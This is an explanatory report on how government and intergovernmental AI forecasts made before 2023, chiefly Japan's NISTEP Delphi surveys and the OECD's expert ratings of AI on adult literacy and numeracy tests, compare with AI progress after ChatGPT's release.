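# How government forecasts of AI made before 2023 compare with what happened after ChatGPT

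## What governments published about AI's future, and how such forecasts can be checked

Between about 2012 and 2022, governments and intergovernmental bodies published many statements about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Japanese officials asked experts when particular technologies would arrive. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, asked computer scientists how well AI could do on reading and mathematics tests for adults. Intelligence and defence staffs described what the world might look like in 2035 or 2050, and national commissions took evidence and made recommendations. Economists estimated how many jobs machines could take over, and the offices that keep national risk registers decided whether to include AI. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers written requests on almost any subject. What these bodies expected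 can now be compared with what has happened since.

The two most important developments to check these forecasts against are general-purpose language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and catastrophic-risk politics. The latter means public policy, institutions and diplomacy that treat mass harm or loss of control from advanced AI as a matter for governments. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is an example. The aim is to find out which official bodies foresaw either development, and whether the methods of those that foresaw neither explain why.

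### Foresight and its products

Foresight is organised work by a public body to explore possible futures for policy, whether or not it produces predictions. In Britain, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises the prime minister and cabinet, has a foresight team that works mostly for civil servants. GO-Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) is a manual for officials who write policy, and it links to similar work by Policy Horizons Canada, Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures and others. In the United States, the best-known foresight publication is the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends*, which has come out every four years since 1997 so that policymakers have it early in each administration. The series may have ended, because in August 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, abolished the group that wrote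 it. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) quoted her charge that the group had been "injecting partisan priorities into intelligence projects".

A forecast is a statement about the future that is specific enough to check because it gives a date, a number or a named event. "By 2030 software will translate a spoken meeting as accurately as a professional interpreter" is a forecast. A scenario describes a possible future to help people plan, usually without giving a probability. It might be a few pages about a 2030 in which schools have stopped teaching foreign languages. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. A scanner in 2017 might have noted that Google researchers had a promising new design for translation software, without claiming anything about 2030.

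Officials make these distinctions deliberately. GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) contrasts futures work with forecasting models, which extend past trends. Analysts can run high and low variants of such a model, but all of them depend on the assumption that the underlying system will keep working as before, which is often wrong over long periods. Futures practitioners drop that assumption and consider a range of outcomes, which they draw as a cone because the range widens further into the future.

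According to the OECD's *Futures & Foresight*, a guide for public servants, people doing foresight choose early signs that will challenge their organisation's view of the world, without estimating how likely those signs are to come true. Because risk assessment puts numbers on probability and impact, the OECD does not strictly count it as foresight. Those numbers also make a risk register easier to check later than a scenario. The OECD uses the term "impact gap" for governments' failure to use good foresight, and blames it on departmental silos, unsupportive senior officials and a dislike of uncertainty.

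### Narrow AI, general AI and language models

Narrow AI is AI built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or spotting tumours on a scan. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which older official reports often call "General AI", is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. These two categories leave out what came next, the general-purpose language model. Such a model is trained mainly on text and handles many different tasks without anyone building it for each. The ChatGPT of 2022 could summarise a contract, write a poem and correct computer code, which no narrow system could do, but it was still far short of AGI.

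Official terms for AI have varied since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by a panel of independent experts with nominees from more than 30 countries, uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) distinguishes large language models, generative AI, foundation models and frontier AI, but notes that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, arguably fits all four categories. An older forecast should therefore get credit for describing the technology, whatever term its writer used.

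The date of a forecast also affects how it should be judged. In GO-Science's timeline, the transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) dates from 2017, the first GPT model from 2018, GPT-2 from 2019 and GPT-3 from 2020. Failing to mention these models is therefore a bigger oversight in a forecast from 2021 than in one from 2014, when none of them existed.

### The record since November 2022

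ChatGPT reportedly had a million users within five days and 100 million within two months. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), is the fullest single source on what AI could do by the end of 2025. Adoption figures appear in two shorter documents, Lynch's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) and AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

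| Date | Milestone | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | GO-Science |
| 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, its first GPT model to take images as well as text | GO-Science |
| 2024 | AI reaches silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with 28 points | Stanford HAI |
| 2025 | AI reaches gold-medal standard, with 35 points, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit | Stanford HAI |
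| By end of 2025 | AI meets or beats the human baseline on long-running tests of English comprehension and general knowledge | Stanford HAI |
| 2024 to 2025 | On a test of repairing real software, AI goes from about 60% of the human baseline to nearly 100% | Stanford HAI |
| 2025 | Robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks | Stanford HAI |
| 2025 | Waymo's driverless cars make about 450,000 trips a week in five US cities | Stanford HAI |
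| February 2026 | At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week | AAP |
| April 2026 | Generative AI has reached 53% of the population within three years of its launch; the US figure is 28.3% | Lynch |

AI continued to improve into 2026. Lynch reports that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps on their own, went from a 20% success rate on one test of practical computer work in 2025 to 77.3% by April 2026.

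The table shows uneven progress, which affects nearly every forecast. AI improved very fast at text, code and mathematics, but in 2025 it lagged far behind at manual work. Abilities were uneven even within one model. In the year of the Olympiad gold, the best model on a clock-reading test read an analogue clock correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. A forecast of "human-level AI" is therefore hard to check as a whole, much harder than a forecast about a particular task.

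### Four tests

A forecast can be good in one respect and useless in another, so it helps to check four things separately: whether it described the development clearly enough that someone who read it beforehand would have recognised what came, whether it gave a date, whether it ranked the development as important compared with the other matters in the same document, and whether anyone in government acted because of it.

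In an invented example, a science ministry publishes a list in 2015 of forty future technologies, ranked by importance. Number 31 reads: "By 2035 a computer will write a competent school essay on any topic from a one-sentence request." A research council sees the list and pays for a small digital archive of pupils' essays.

The ministry did fairly well at naming the technology. ChatGPT does exactly what entry 31 describes, but the entry doesn't mention that the same program would also translate and write code, so it deserves half credit as a forecast of general-purpose language models. The predicted date was about thirteen years too late, and the ministry ranked the technology too low, below thirty others. The ministry took some action, but none that helped schools decide what to do about homework in 2023. Both the ministry claiming a success and a critic claiming a failure could quote the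 entry accurately.

The fourth test needs a defence because it doesn't measure accuracy. The US National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. If a warning leads a government to prevent the harm, the warning will turn out false but will have been useful. However, GO-Science admits that officials will find it hard to prove afterwards that a good decision came from futures work, so the test can only count action that left written records.

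### Dates that have not arrived

Many official forecasts name a year such as 2035 or 2050. If the event happens before then, the forecast was too late, and readers can calculate the error immediately by subtracting the year of the event from the year in the forecast. They can't tell that a forecast was too early until the named year has passed. For example, if a forecaster in 2015 gave 2050 for something that arrived in 2022, the forecast was 28 years too late.

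Nobody can call a forecast of 2035 too early until that year has passed without the event. If the event has not happened by 2026, it may still happen in 2028, which would make the forecast too late, in 2035 as predicted, or in 2050, which would make the forecast too early.

A count made in 2026 of long-range forecasts will find many dates that proved too late and very few that proved too early, even if the forecasters erred equally in both directions. A large number of dates that proved too late is therefore not enough to show that officials were too cautious. To show that, an assessment also has to report the dates that are still open, and give extra weight to forecasts for years already past, such as 2020 or 2025, where both kinds of error are visible.

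A forecast that something will happen "by 2035" is literally correct if it happens in 2022, but it will still have misled any planner who took 2035 as the expected year. When the date is the median of many experts' answers, an early arrival counts against the group's central estimate but not against every expert, since about half of them named an earlier year.

### Hindsight, and scenarios read as predictions

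*How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that most arguments about long-range forecasting were purely anecdotal. Supporters list a few old forecasts that look prescient, and skeptics list a few that failed badly. One example in the review is a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A reader today could call this a strikingly good description of a language model, with a date a couple of decades too early, or could dismiss it because the forecaster never defined a high-IQ machine.

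A two-hundred-page government report contains so many statements about the future that some will probably seem to describe ChatGPT. A reader can guard against this by deciding what would count as a correct forecast before opening the report, then reading the sentences around any apparent match, including those about technologies that never came.

It is also a mistake to score a scenario as a prediction. GO-Science wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030, from "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" to "AI Disappoints". They cannot all come true, and they are not a fair sample of what GO-Science thought likely, because it deliberately left out largely benign futures and any new government policy. The OECD's *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* describes 25 possible disruptions between 2030 and 2050 and likewise warns that they are "not predictions".

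Scenarios should still be open to criticism despite that warning. If every scenario in a set leaves out what happened, planners who used the set tested their policies against the wrong range of futures, and that is a failure whatever the disclaimer. In the 2021 edition of *Global Trends*, the National Intelligence Council said its five scenarios for 2040 were not meant as predictions, but its chapters on demographics, the environment, economics and technology offered projections "with a reasonable degree of confidence". Its statements about technology can therefore be checked as forecasts. The Council's parent office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), also treated the work as forecasting, describing the group behind the report in a 2025 fact sheet as having been meant as a "long-range forecasting arm".

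### How accurate technology forecasts have been

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked old forecasts against events and tested whether any of nine attributes were associated with success. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the study used 310 verified forecasts. It also describes a larger follow-up for the US Defense Department, in which analysts drew 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them.

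Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2015 for 2035 has a twenty-year horizon, so it would pass if the event came between 2029 and 2041. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that about 38 to 39% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded under this rule, compared with 14% of those with horizons of eleven years or more, despite their wider margins.

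Of the nine attributes, only time horizon and method made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, gave the most accurate forecasts overall and were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. A Delphi survey, which asks experts the same questions at least twice and shows them the group's earlier answers in between, should therefore be better at predicting whether something will happen than when. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters overestimated the wait about as often as they underestimated it. If official AI forecasts mostly predicted events later than they happened, even among forecasts whose year has passed, the cause was something more specific than the general difficulty of forecasting. Forecasts in government documents took more interpretation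 than those in other sources but had similar success rates.

Other studies found much better results. Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and had ten senior Army scientists score them, allowing partial credit. The average score was 0.76, with information technologies (sensing, cyber, command and control) at 0.87 and physical technologies, such as weapons and vehicles, at 0.65. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) had found a similar split among a hundred forecasts made in 1967 about the year 2000. Panellists judged fewer than half of the hundred good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communications. Albright attributed this to steady trends in computing power and prices that were already under way in 1967 and that forecasters could extend.

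The two studies defined success differently, which makes the gap between 14% and 76% less alarming. Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology would exist by 2020, so one that arrived in 2005 counted as a success. Under the rule that Fye and colleagues used, the same early arrival could count as a miss. Neither figure is strong evidence, though. Open Philanthropy notes that the old forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and that there is usually no simple baseline for judging how hard their questions were. It also doubted the model of random guessing against which Fye and colleagues measured success.

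These studies measure how many forecasts came true, but they don't also check whether anyone had forecast the technologies that arrived. For language models, this is the gap that matters. Kott and Perconti acknowledge it as perhaps the most serious limitation of their own study, and one common in the field, because a country can suffer as much from a technology that nobody predicted as from a prediction that failed.

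## Japan's expert surveys and their dates for language technology

Since 1971 the Japanese government has surveyed scientists and engineers about every five years on when they expect technologies to arrive. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a research institute of the science ministry, runs the surveys to inform the government's five-year science plans. The eleventh, in 2019, was the last full survey before ChatGPT. That year NISTEP asked experts when computers would write natural-sounding text, hold a natural conversation and do a secretary's paperwork, so a reader can now work out how many years off the answers were.

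### How NISTEP arrives at a year

NISTEP's Delphi surveys begin with a list of topics. According to slides from the science ministry, MEXT, an eleven-member committee and seven field panels with 74 members drew up the 2019 list. They worked from the previous survey's topics, 233 signals from horizon scanning, workshops with academic societies and a map of 895 active research areas. NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019), an English summary, describes 702 topics that the panels expected to be realised by 2050 and considered vital for the future. The experts surveyed could give dates only for listed topics, so a technology that no panel proposed did not get one.

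The questionnaire went online on 20 February 2019, the same month OpenAI announced GPT-2. NISTEP's detailed results for information technology, *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019), record 6,697 respondents across all fields in this first round. Experts rated each topic's importance for Japan and Japan's competitiveness in it, selected the policies it needed, and gave two dates. Technical realisation is the year a technology first works somewhere in the world, though NISTEP requires only that researchers in a laboratory can see how to develop it. Social realisation is the year it is available for use in Japanese society or, for some topics, widely used there.

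Experts chose from a fixed list of answers: "already realised", "by 2025", one of five five-year bands from 2026–2030 to 2046–2050, "2051 or later", "never" or "don't know". In May and June, NISTEP showed them the first-round totals and asked them to reconsider, and 5,352 people answered this second round. NISTEP then published the median for each topic as a single year.

The median year is less precise than it looks because the experts ticked bands of years. If 30 experts out of 100 tick "by 2025", 40 tick "2026–2030" and 30 tick something later, the middle expert is halfway through the 2026–2030 band. The median is then about 2028, though no expert gave that year. A difference of a year between two topics therefore means very little. The median also does not show how much the experts disagreed.

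### Four forecasts about language

Four of the 2019 topics closely resemble what people now do with general-purpose language models. The generation topic covered producing text, images and sound on request that people would not find unnatural. The dialogue topic had a similar standard for conversation. The secretarial topic was the most demanding, since it covered carrying out a budget, finding a time and place for large meetings, preparing papers, and writing proposals and reports.

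| Topic | Technical realisation | Social realisation | Importance (−2 to +2) | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting wanted information from free-form text and conversation | 2026 | 2029 | 1.28 | 252 |
| Generating natural-seeming text, images and sound | 2027 | 2029 | 0.74 | 199 |
| AI that takes over secretarial work | 2027 | 2030 | 0.92 | 152 |
| Conversing naturally with people | 2028 | 2030 | 0.98 | 242 |

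Calculating the forecast error requires an arrival date for each technology, but the survey's wording leaves those dates open to argument. It seems fairest to try both the earliest and the latest reasonable dates and check whether the conclusion changes.

The early date for the technical realisation of generation is 2020, because GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs on request that year and NISTEP's definition requires only a good prospect in the laboratory. The early date for social realisation is 2022, when the public got both ChatGPT and image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Because the topic includes sound, a stricter judge would wait until about 2024, by which time anyone could also generate a song or a convincing voice. An even stricter standard would require that nobody ever notice anything odd in the output, but human writers don't meet that standard either.

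Dialogue is harder to judge, because whether it sounds natural depends on the listener. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), both NISTEP researchers, write in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移* that ChatGPT converses so naturally that users feel they are talking to a person, and that it caught on remarkably quickly from the start of 2023. On that view, both kinds of realisation date from ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

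The late date comes from a Turing test reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), in which judges chatted for five minutes with a human and an AI system at the same time and then had to pick out the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a human-like character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, well above the 50% that guessing would give. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1, which had the same instructions, 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. They picked GPT-4o, which had no character to play, only 21% of the time, slightly less than the 23% for ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s.

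That last result is a reason not to treat the Turing test as the standard for NISTEP's topic. Millions of people were chatting comfortably with GPT-4o at the time, and it failed because judges looking for a machine could tell it was one. NISTEP had asked for conversation that feels natural, which a system can provide without fooling anybody. In other respects the experiment was easier than the topic, because the chats were short, typed and not in Japanese. Still, 2025 is a sensible latest date for natural dialogue working somewhere in the world, because by then a machine could pass for a person more often than real people did.

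For extracting information, the early date is again 2022, since ChatGPT could already pull the main terms out of a contract. But it also made things up, so someone who needs dependable answers could choose 2025 instead. By the end of that year, AI had matched or beaten people on the long-running comprehension tests that Stanford HAI tracks.

The date for the secretarial topic depends on how much of the job a system must do. AI could draft reports and proposals in 2022. Arranging meetings and spending money under a budget require an agent that can act over many steps. On the test of computer work that Lynch reports, such agents failed most tasks in 2025 but completed most by April 2026. That supports a technical date of about 2026 for the whole job. The date of social realisation, when Japanese offices hand over the whole job, is still open.

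| Topic | Early date for arrival | Late date for arrival | Technical forecast too late by | Social forecast too late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting information | 2022 | 2025 | 1 to 4 years | 4 to 7 years |
| Generating text, images and sound | 2020 (technical), 2022 (social) | 2024 | 3 to 7 years | 5 to 7 years |
| Secretarial work | 2022 | 2026 (technical), open (social) | 1 to 5 years | 8 years, or open |
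| Natural dialogue | 2022 | 2025 | 3 to 6 years | 5 to 8 years |

All four technical forecasts were too late on either reading, though on the strict reading those for extraction and secretarial work were off by only one year. They were not bad for forecasts made in 2019, since the experts expected all four technologies within about a decade and they arrived sooner. The experts were also roughly right about the time between laboratory and public use. They allowed two years for generation, and ChatGPT came out two years after GPT-3.

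Most of the survey's dates are still to come, so four forecasts that were too late don't prove that the experts were cautious about technology in general. The order of the dates is more informative because it can already be checked. The same survey put the technical realisation of robots that inspect buildings in 2025, and that of driverless tractors and unstaffed factories, shops, warehouses and home delivery in 2026. The experts therefore expected machines to deliver parcels without human help a year before they could write acceptable prose. The prose came first by a wide margin, as robots were still failing at most household tasks in 2025.

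### One technology, many entries

Foreseeing machine-written text is different from foreseeing general-purpose language models. The 2019 list divides language tasks among several fields. Language generation and dialogue are under data science and AI. Secretarial work is under the design of future society, as is real-time translation of film dialogue (2027 for technical realisation). Automatic programming, which NISTEP combined with debugging and testing, is under computer systems, with dates of 2029 and 2032. Automatic drafting of laws is under policy support, with dates of 2028 and 2033.

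A single model can now write, converse, translate and program, but NISTEP's survey did not ask when one system would do all four. The survey's format made such a question unlikely, because panels divided information technology into eleven subfields and wrote separate topics for each. Experts answered the topics they knew about, so 199 people dated text generation, 115 dated automatic programming and 69 dated the drafting of laws. The survey gave them no place to record a suspicion that the same advance would deliver all three.

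Programming looked harder than conversation when treated as a software engineering problem, and the experts gave it a later date. But it came from the same models, which were trained on code as well as prose. By the end of 2025, about four years before the technical date, AI had nearly reached the human baseline on the software repair test that Stanford HAI reports. The topic also included a one-stop catalogue of the world's open-source software, which has no obvious counterpart. The 2019 survey deserves perhaps half credit for naming the development, because it described most of the abilities but missed that the same models would have them.

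### Why generation ranked low

The survey did worse at judging importance. Generation scored 0.74 on a scale from −2 to +2, while the top topic in the field, AI and robots to relieve Japan's shortage of farm workers, scored 1.57. More than sixty of the 107 information-technology topics scored higher than generation, which ranked ninth among the eleven topics on data science and AI.

The experts saw some value in language technology, ranking the extraction of information from text twelfth in the whole field, with a score of 1.28. They evidently thought reading text would be a much more useful ability for machines than writing it, and could not know that the same models would do both.

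NISTEP asked how important each topic was to Japan at that moment for achieving a desirable society thirty years later, so a low score is not quite a prediction of small effects. A country short of farm workers might put farm robots first even if it expected machine-written text to change the world. The scores also come from different groups of respondents, 83 people for farm automation and 199 for text generation, so small gaps between scores mean little. The gap here is large, however. The survey was meant to inform Japan's sixth science and innovation plan, and an official looking for priorities in it would have found machine-written text far down the ranking.

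Most of the experts who correctly expected machines to produce convincing text and pictures did not expect this to become a matter for lawmakers. For social realisation of generation, 26% selected legal regulation as a necessary measure, and the same share selected work on ethical, legal and social issues. For dialogue, the figures were 27% and 31%. By contrast, 90% wanted legal changes for online voting.

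The information-technology panels' closest topic to the politics of advanced AI was a social consensus on relations between machines and people, including new "three laws" for machines and supporting legislation. Experts dated it 2035, among the latest of all 107 topics, and 71% thought it would require legal regulation. The topic describes a stable society in which people and machines coexist, and does not mention mass harm or loss of control. Even the survey's most drastic social forecast, that about 30% of working-age people would not be working by 2036, concerned jobs rather than those risks.

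### Does convergence bury foresight?

The second round may explain the late dates. An expert who answered "by 2025" and then learns that most colleagues chose 2026–2030 may switch because it is more comfortable to agree. Supporters of the Delphi method regard this as learning from the group, but the same pressure could also sway the few experts who have noticed something the rest have missed.

NISTEP once changed its practice to keep far-sighted minority views from disappearing. For the tenth survey, which questioned experts in September and October 2014, it based its main analysis on the first-round answers. Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *第10回科学技術予測調査 分野別科学技術予測の詳細分析*, then compared the two rounds to see how repeating the questions had affected the answers. They recall that NISTEP had run a survey in 1986, a few months before physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors, materials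 that carry current without resistance at much higher temperatures than scientists had thought possible. Some respondents had written comments suggesting that a breakthrough might come early, but the aggregated result did not reflect them.

This is a single case, and people remember it because the hints proved right. To judge how reliable the method is, one would also have to know how many other isolated optimists wrote that year about breakthroughs that never came. The 2014 comparison of survey rounds is better evidence.

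It covered 932 topics. In the second round, the median date for technical realisation moved more than a year later for 22% of topics and more than a year earlier for 6%. Yokoo and Koshiba summarise this as a shift in about a fifth of topics, usually to two or three years later. The range of answers narrowed more often than the median moved, in around half of all topics, and tended to settle at about five years.

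Among experts who took part in both rounds, 85% of the answers on technical dates did not change, 11% moved towards the most common answer and just under 5% moved away from it. Most changes were to the earliest and latest dates. About a fifth of answers naming a year up to 2020 moved later, often by two or five years, and about a fifth of those after 2030 changed, mostly to dates at least five years earlier. Repeating the survey therefore moderated some of the optimistic forecasts, which a government would want to hear if a technology were about to arrive earlier than expected.

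Even this modest effect may partly reflect a change in who answered rather than experts changing their minds. Only 45% of the 2014 respondents came back for the second round. Yokoo and Koshiba found that first-round answers differed more between people who dropped out and people who stayed than overall answers differed between the two rounds. The 2019 survey kept about 80% of its respondents, so it is less open to this problem.

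Convergence may help explain why the dates for language were late. If the generation topic was among the fifth of topics that moved, and the second round pushed it back by three years, its technical date would otherwise have been 2024 instead of 2027. Convergence could then account for the whole error if generation arrived in 2024, which is the date by a strict standard, but for less than half if it arrived in 2020. Four out of five topics probably did not move much, so convergence most likely contributed less than in either case.

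Experts' general habit of choosing a date roughly six to eleven years away seems to have mattered more. In 2019 the most common answer for technical realisation was 2026–2030 for 84 of the 107 information-technology topics, from supercomputers to shopping habits. In the first round of 2014, when experts could name any year, the median was exactly 2020 or exactly 2025 for about two thirds of the topics. In both surveys, experts favoured these dates before any group pressure could act on them. The forecasts for language look like this default answer with small adjustments, and show little sign that anyone had extrapolated from the progress of language models in particular.

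The choice of experts may have contributed. In 2019, 69% of second-round respondents on information technology worked in universities, and 2% were in their twenties. Across all fields, the share of respondents from companies and other non-academic, non-public employers fell from 36% in 2014 to 15% in 2019. Companies such as Google and OpenAI were building the largest language models, and a mostly academic group in Japan was not well placed to follow their work. This explanation remains a guess without a breakdown of the answers by employer.

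### The defence from past results

Defenders of the surveys can point out that about two thirds of the topics in the first five came true, a figure Yokoo and Koshiba cite. For the most thorough recent check, NISTEP commissioned the Institute for Future Engineering, a Tokyo research body, to review its surveys from the 1990s. According to the institute's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2022), reviews up to 2010 had found about two thirds of topics at least partly realised, and the new review raised this to about 70%.

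The institute's staff reviewed 1,596 topics, including 147 that an earlier review had marked as unrealised. They searched press releases and news reports for evidence, asked NISTEP's network of experts about unclear cases, and had specialists in each field make the final judgements. The method was careful, and including the earlier failures makes it less likely that the staff picked easy cases. But "partly realised" is a generous category, because a topic qualifies if some of several listed items have come about, or if its wording is vague and something like it exists.

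More importantly, the 70% doesn't measure whether the experts got the dates right. The reviewers asked whether a technology existed by the time of the review, at least twenty years after most of the topics had been set, so a technology that experts expected in 2005 and that arrived in 2020 would count as a success. The result fits Fye and colleagues' finding, across many kinds of forecasts, that experts are better at judging whether something will happen than when.

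The record also does not answer the complaint that the surveys bury foresight. The panels choose topics that they already expect to be realised, which partly explains the high success rate, and the review can only assess topics that were on the list. The survey could still have lost the remarks about superconductors in 1986 even if every listed topic had come true. The record does show that the panels' lists are a reasonable guide to what will happen eventually. That is of some use to a research ministry planning over decades, but much less to an education ministry that needs to know what will affect homework in three years' time.

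NISTEP went back to using second-round answers in 2019. Yokoo and Koshiba had concluded that repetition remained useful for emerging technologies, where experts are few and unsure of their answers. NISTEP has since looked for outliers in another way. Kurogi (2025), in *第12回科学技術予測調査*, describes three surveys between 2020 and 2023 in which NISTEP asked its network of experts to name technologies themselves. From the second survey on, respondents could separately enter any technology that might never work but would bring great changes if it did. The surveys collected more than 2,300 answers, and AI drew attention from specialists well outside computing. Experts could enter a warning like the one about superconductors in such a system, but someone at NISTEP would still have to notice it among the other answers.

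### Forty years of AI topics

The number of AI topics in the surveys has risen and fallen with enthusiasm for the field. Kishimoto and Tomizawa searched the database of all the surveys, which holds about 10,000 topics, for "AI" and its Japanese equivalent. They found 13 topics in the 1987 survey, 14 in 1992, 10 in 1997, 5 in 2001, 1 in 2005 and none in 2010. The count then rose to 6 in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in the latest survey. AI topics made up about 4% of all topics in 2019 and 5% in the latest survey.

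They connect the two peaks with the AI booms that began around 1980 and 2010, and note that panels choose their topics a few years before a survey comes out. This suggests that the panels followed interest in AI more than they anticipated it. The year with no AI topics came at the very start of the boom that produced language models.

The keyword search's count of 29 is too low because it omits the 2019 topics on generation and dialogue, which contain neither term. The count can therefore change with a panel's wording even when its forecasts are the same.

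The 1987 and 1992 surveys included a workstation that would stand in for a secretary. Those of 1992 and 1997 included a conversational AI that would offer hints to people looking for new ideas, which is a fair description of how many people use ChatGPT. Experts gave this AI importance scores of 49 and 46 on Kishimoto and Tomizawa's hundred-point scale. Japanese experts had thus named part of the development about thirty years in advance, but a later panel, looking at an unfashionable field, removed it from the list before the technology existed.

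When AI returned to the survey in 2015, one of its six topics was a system that understands what people are saying and joins in the conversation. It scored 72. A portable AI the size of a lunch box scored highest, at 83. The other four topics were systems to make a first diagnosis for family doctors, teach foreign languages, propose settlements in disputes and referee sports. A general-purpose model can attempt at least three of these jobs, but the 2015 panels, like those of 2019, listed each one separately.

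The latest survey, the twelfth, ran in 2024. NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024) reports that it covered 836 topics, with a horizon of 2055. ChatGPT had been out for more than a year, so the panels cannot be credited with foreseeing language models, but their list reflects them. One topic is a general AI that performs at or above the level of human experts, with an importance score of 79. Another, at 78, is measures to deal with the "singularity", which the panels describe as the birth of AI that surpasses humans. Preventing the spread of false information, at 85, and using AI to create jobs and halve working hours, at 86, both scored higher. Neither general AI nor the singularity was among the 29 AI topics of 2019.

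Even after ChatGPT's arrival, the experts ranked other topics above AI. Koiwai's (2026) news report on the full results, in *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測*, lists the five topics that more than 4,700 experts considered most important: recycling materials in battery production, managing urban floods, warning of failing river embankments, keeping intruders out of control systems, and forecasting weather and disaster risks in fine detail.

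## The OECD's expert ratings of AI on adult reading and mathematics tests

The OECD showed computer scientists the questions from a test that adults take and asked them whether AI could answer each one. This was a more concrete task than the one given to Japan's experts, who read a short description of a technology and predicted when it would arrive. The OECD collected ratings in 2016 and again in 2021 and 2022, and each time it also asked what AI would be able to do in 2026. The last answers came in about two months before ChatGPT's release.

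### Turning opinions into a score

The test is the Survey of Adult Skills, usually called PIAAC after the programme that runs it. About 250,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 39 countries and economies took it between 2011 and 2018. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023), the main account of the AI ratings, covers 57 literacy questions and 56 numeracy questions. The literacy questions test reading but not writing, with tasks such as finding a fact in a job advertisement or comparing several web pages. The numeracy questions test everyday mathematics, such as working out a budget, and many use pictures, maps, charts or tables.

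PIAAC places questions and people on the same scale, from below Level 1 to Level 5. An adult in the middle of Level 3 answers about two thirds of Level 3 questions correctly, and does better on easier questions and worse on harder ones.

The experts had to imagine AI systems for PIAAC, because there was no reason to expect that anyone had built one. The OECD told them to imagine one system for the whole literacy test and another for the whole numeracy test, and to assume that a team had one year and one million dollars to adapt techniques already described in the research literature. In 2016, eleven experts answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each question during a two-day meeting. In December 2021, another panel of eleven, six of them from the first panel, used a five-step scale from 0% (certain that AI would fail) to 100% (certain that it would succeed). They filled in the survey online,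 saw how the group had answered, and talked for four hours. They could then revise their ratings, as in a Delphi survey, but none did.

The OECD counted a question as solved if more than half of the experts thought AI could answer it, leaving out those who answered "maybe" or "don't know". AI's score was the share of questions solved, excluding the few on which the experts tied.

Unlike an adult's test score, AI's score is the share of questions that most experts think it could answer correctly. Suppose that six of eleven experts say yes to every question and the other five say no. AI then scores 100%, although nearly half the panel expected it to fail completely. If one of the six switched to no, the score would drop to zero. The majority rule therefore works badly when experts are almost evenly split, though it works well when they mostly agree.

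### Reading, and the forecasts for 2026

By this count, AI could answer 55% of the literacy questions in 2016 and 80% in 2021. The average adult would get 50% and an adult at Level 3 would get 67%. About 90% of adults in OECD countries are at Level 3 or below, so the panel in effect rated AI as a better reader than most people a year before ChatGPT came out.

| Questions | Rated in 2016 | Rated in 2021–22 | Three experts' 2016 projection for 2026 | Later experts' projection for 2026 |
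|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy, Level 3 | 48% | 68% | 91% | 100% |
| Literacy, Level 4 and above | 20% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Literacy, whole test | 55% | 80% | – | 100% |
| Numeracy, Level 3 | 82% | 63% | 86% | 100% |
| Numeracy, Level 4 and above | 75% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Numeracy, whole test | 80% | 66% | – | 100% |

The rise in AI's literacy score is probably real. In 2021, an average of 78% of the experts who gave a definite answer on a question agreed with each other. The change in the panel's membership doesn't explain the rise, because the score rose even more among the six experts who sat on both panels, from 48% to 85%. The evidence is weakest at the top of the scale, where the jump from 20% to 70% depends on about ten questions.

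Three members of the 2016 panel, Ernest Davis, Ken Forbus and Art Graesser, also rated what AI would be able to do in 2026. Their literacy forecast was good, even though they made it a year before Google researchers published the transformer. They expected AI to answer four fifths of the hardest reading questions. Their numeracy forecast was much too cautious. They expected AI to score 40% on the hardest questions, but in 2025 it solved Mathematical Olympiad problems that are far harder than anything in PIAAC. The later group expected AI to solve every question in both tests by 2026.

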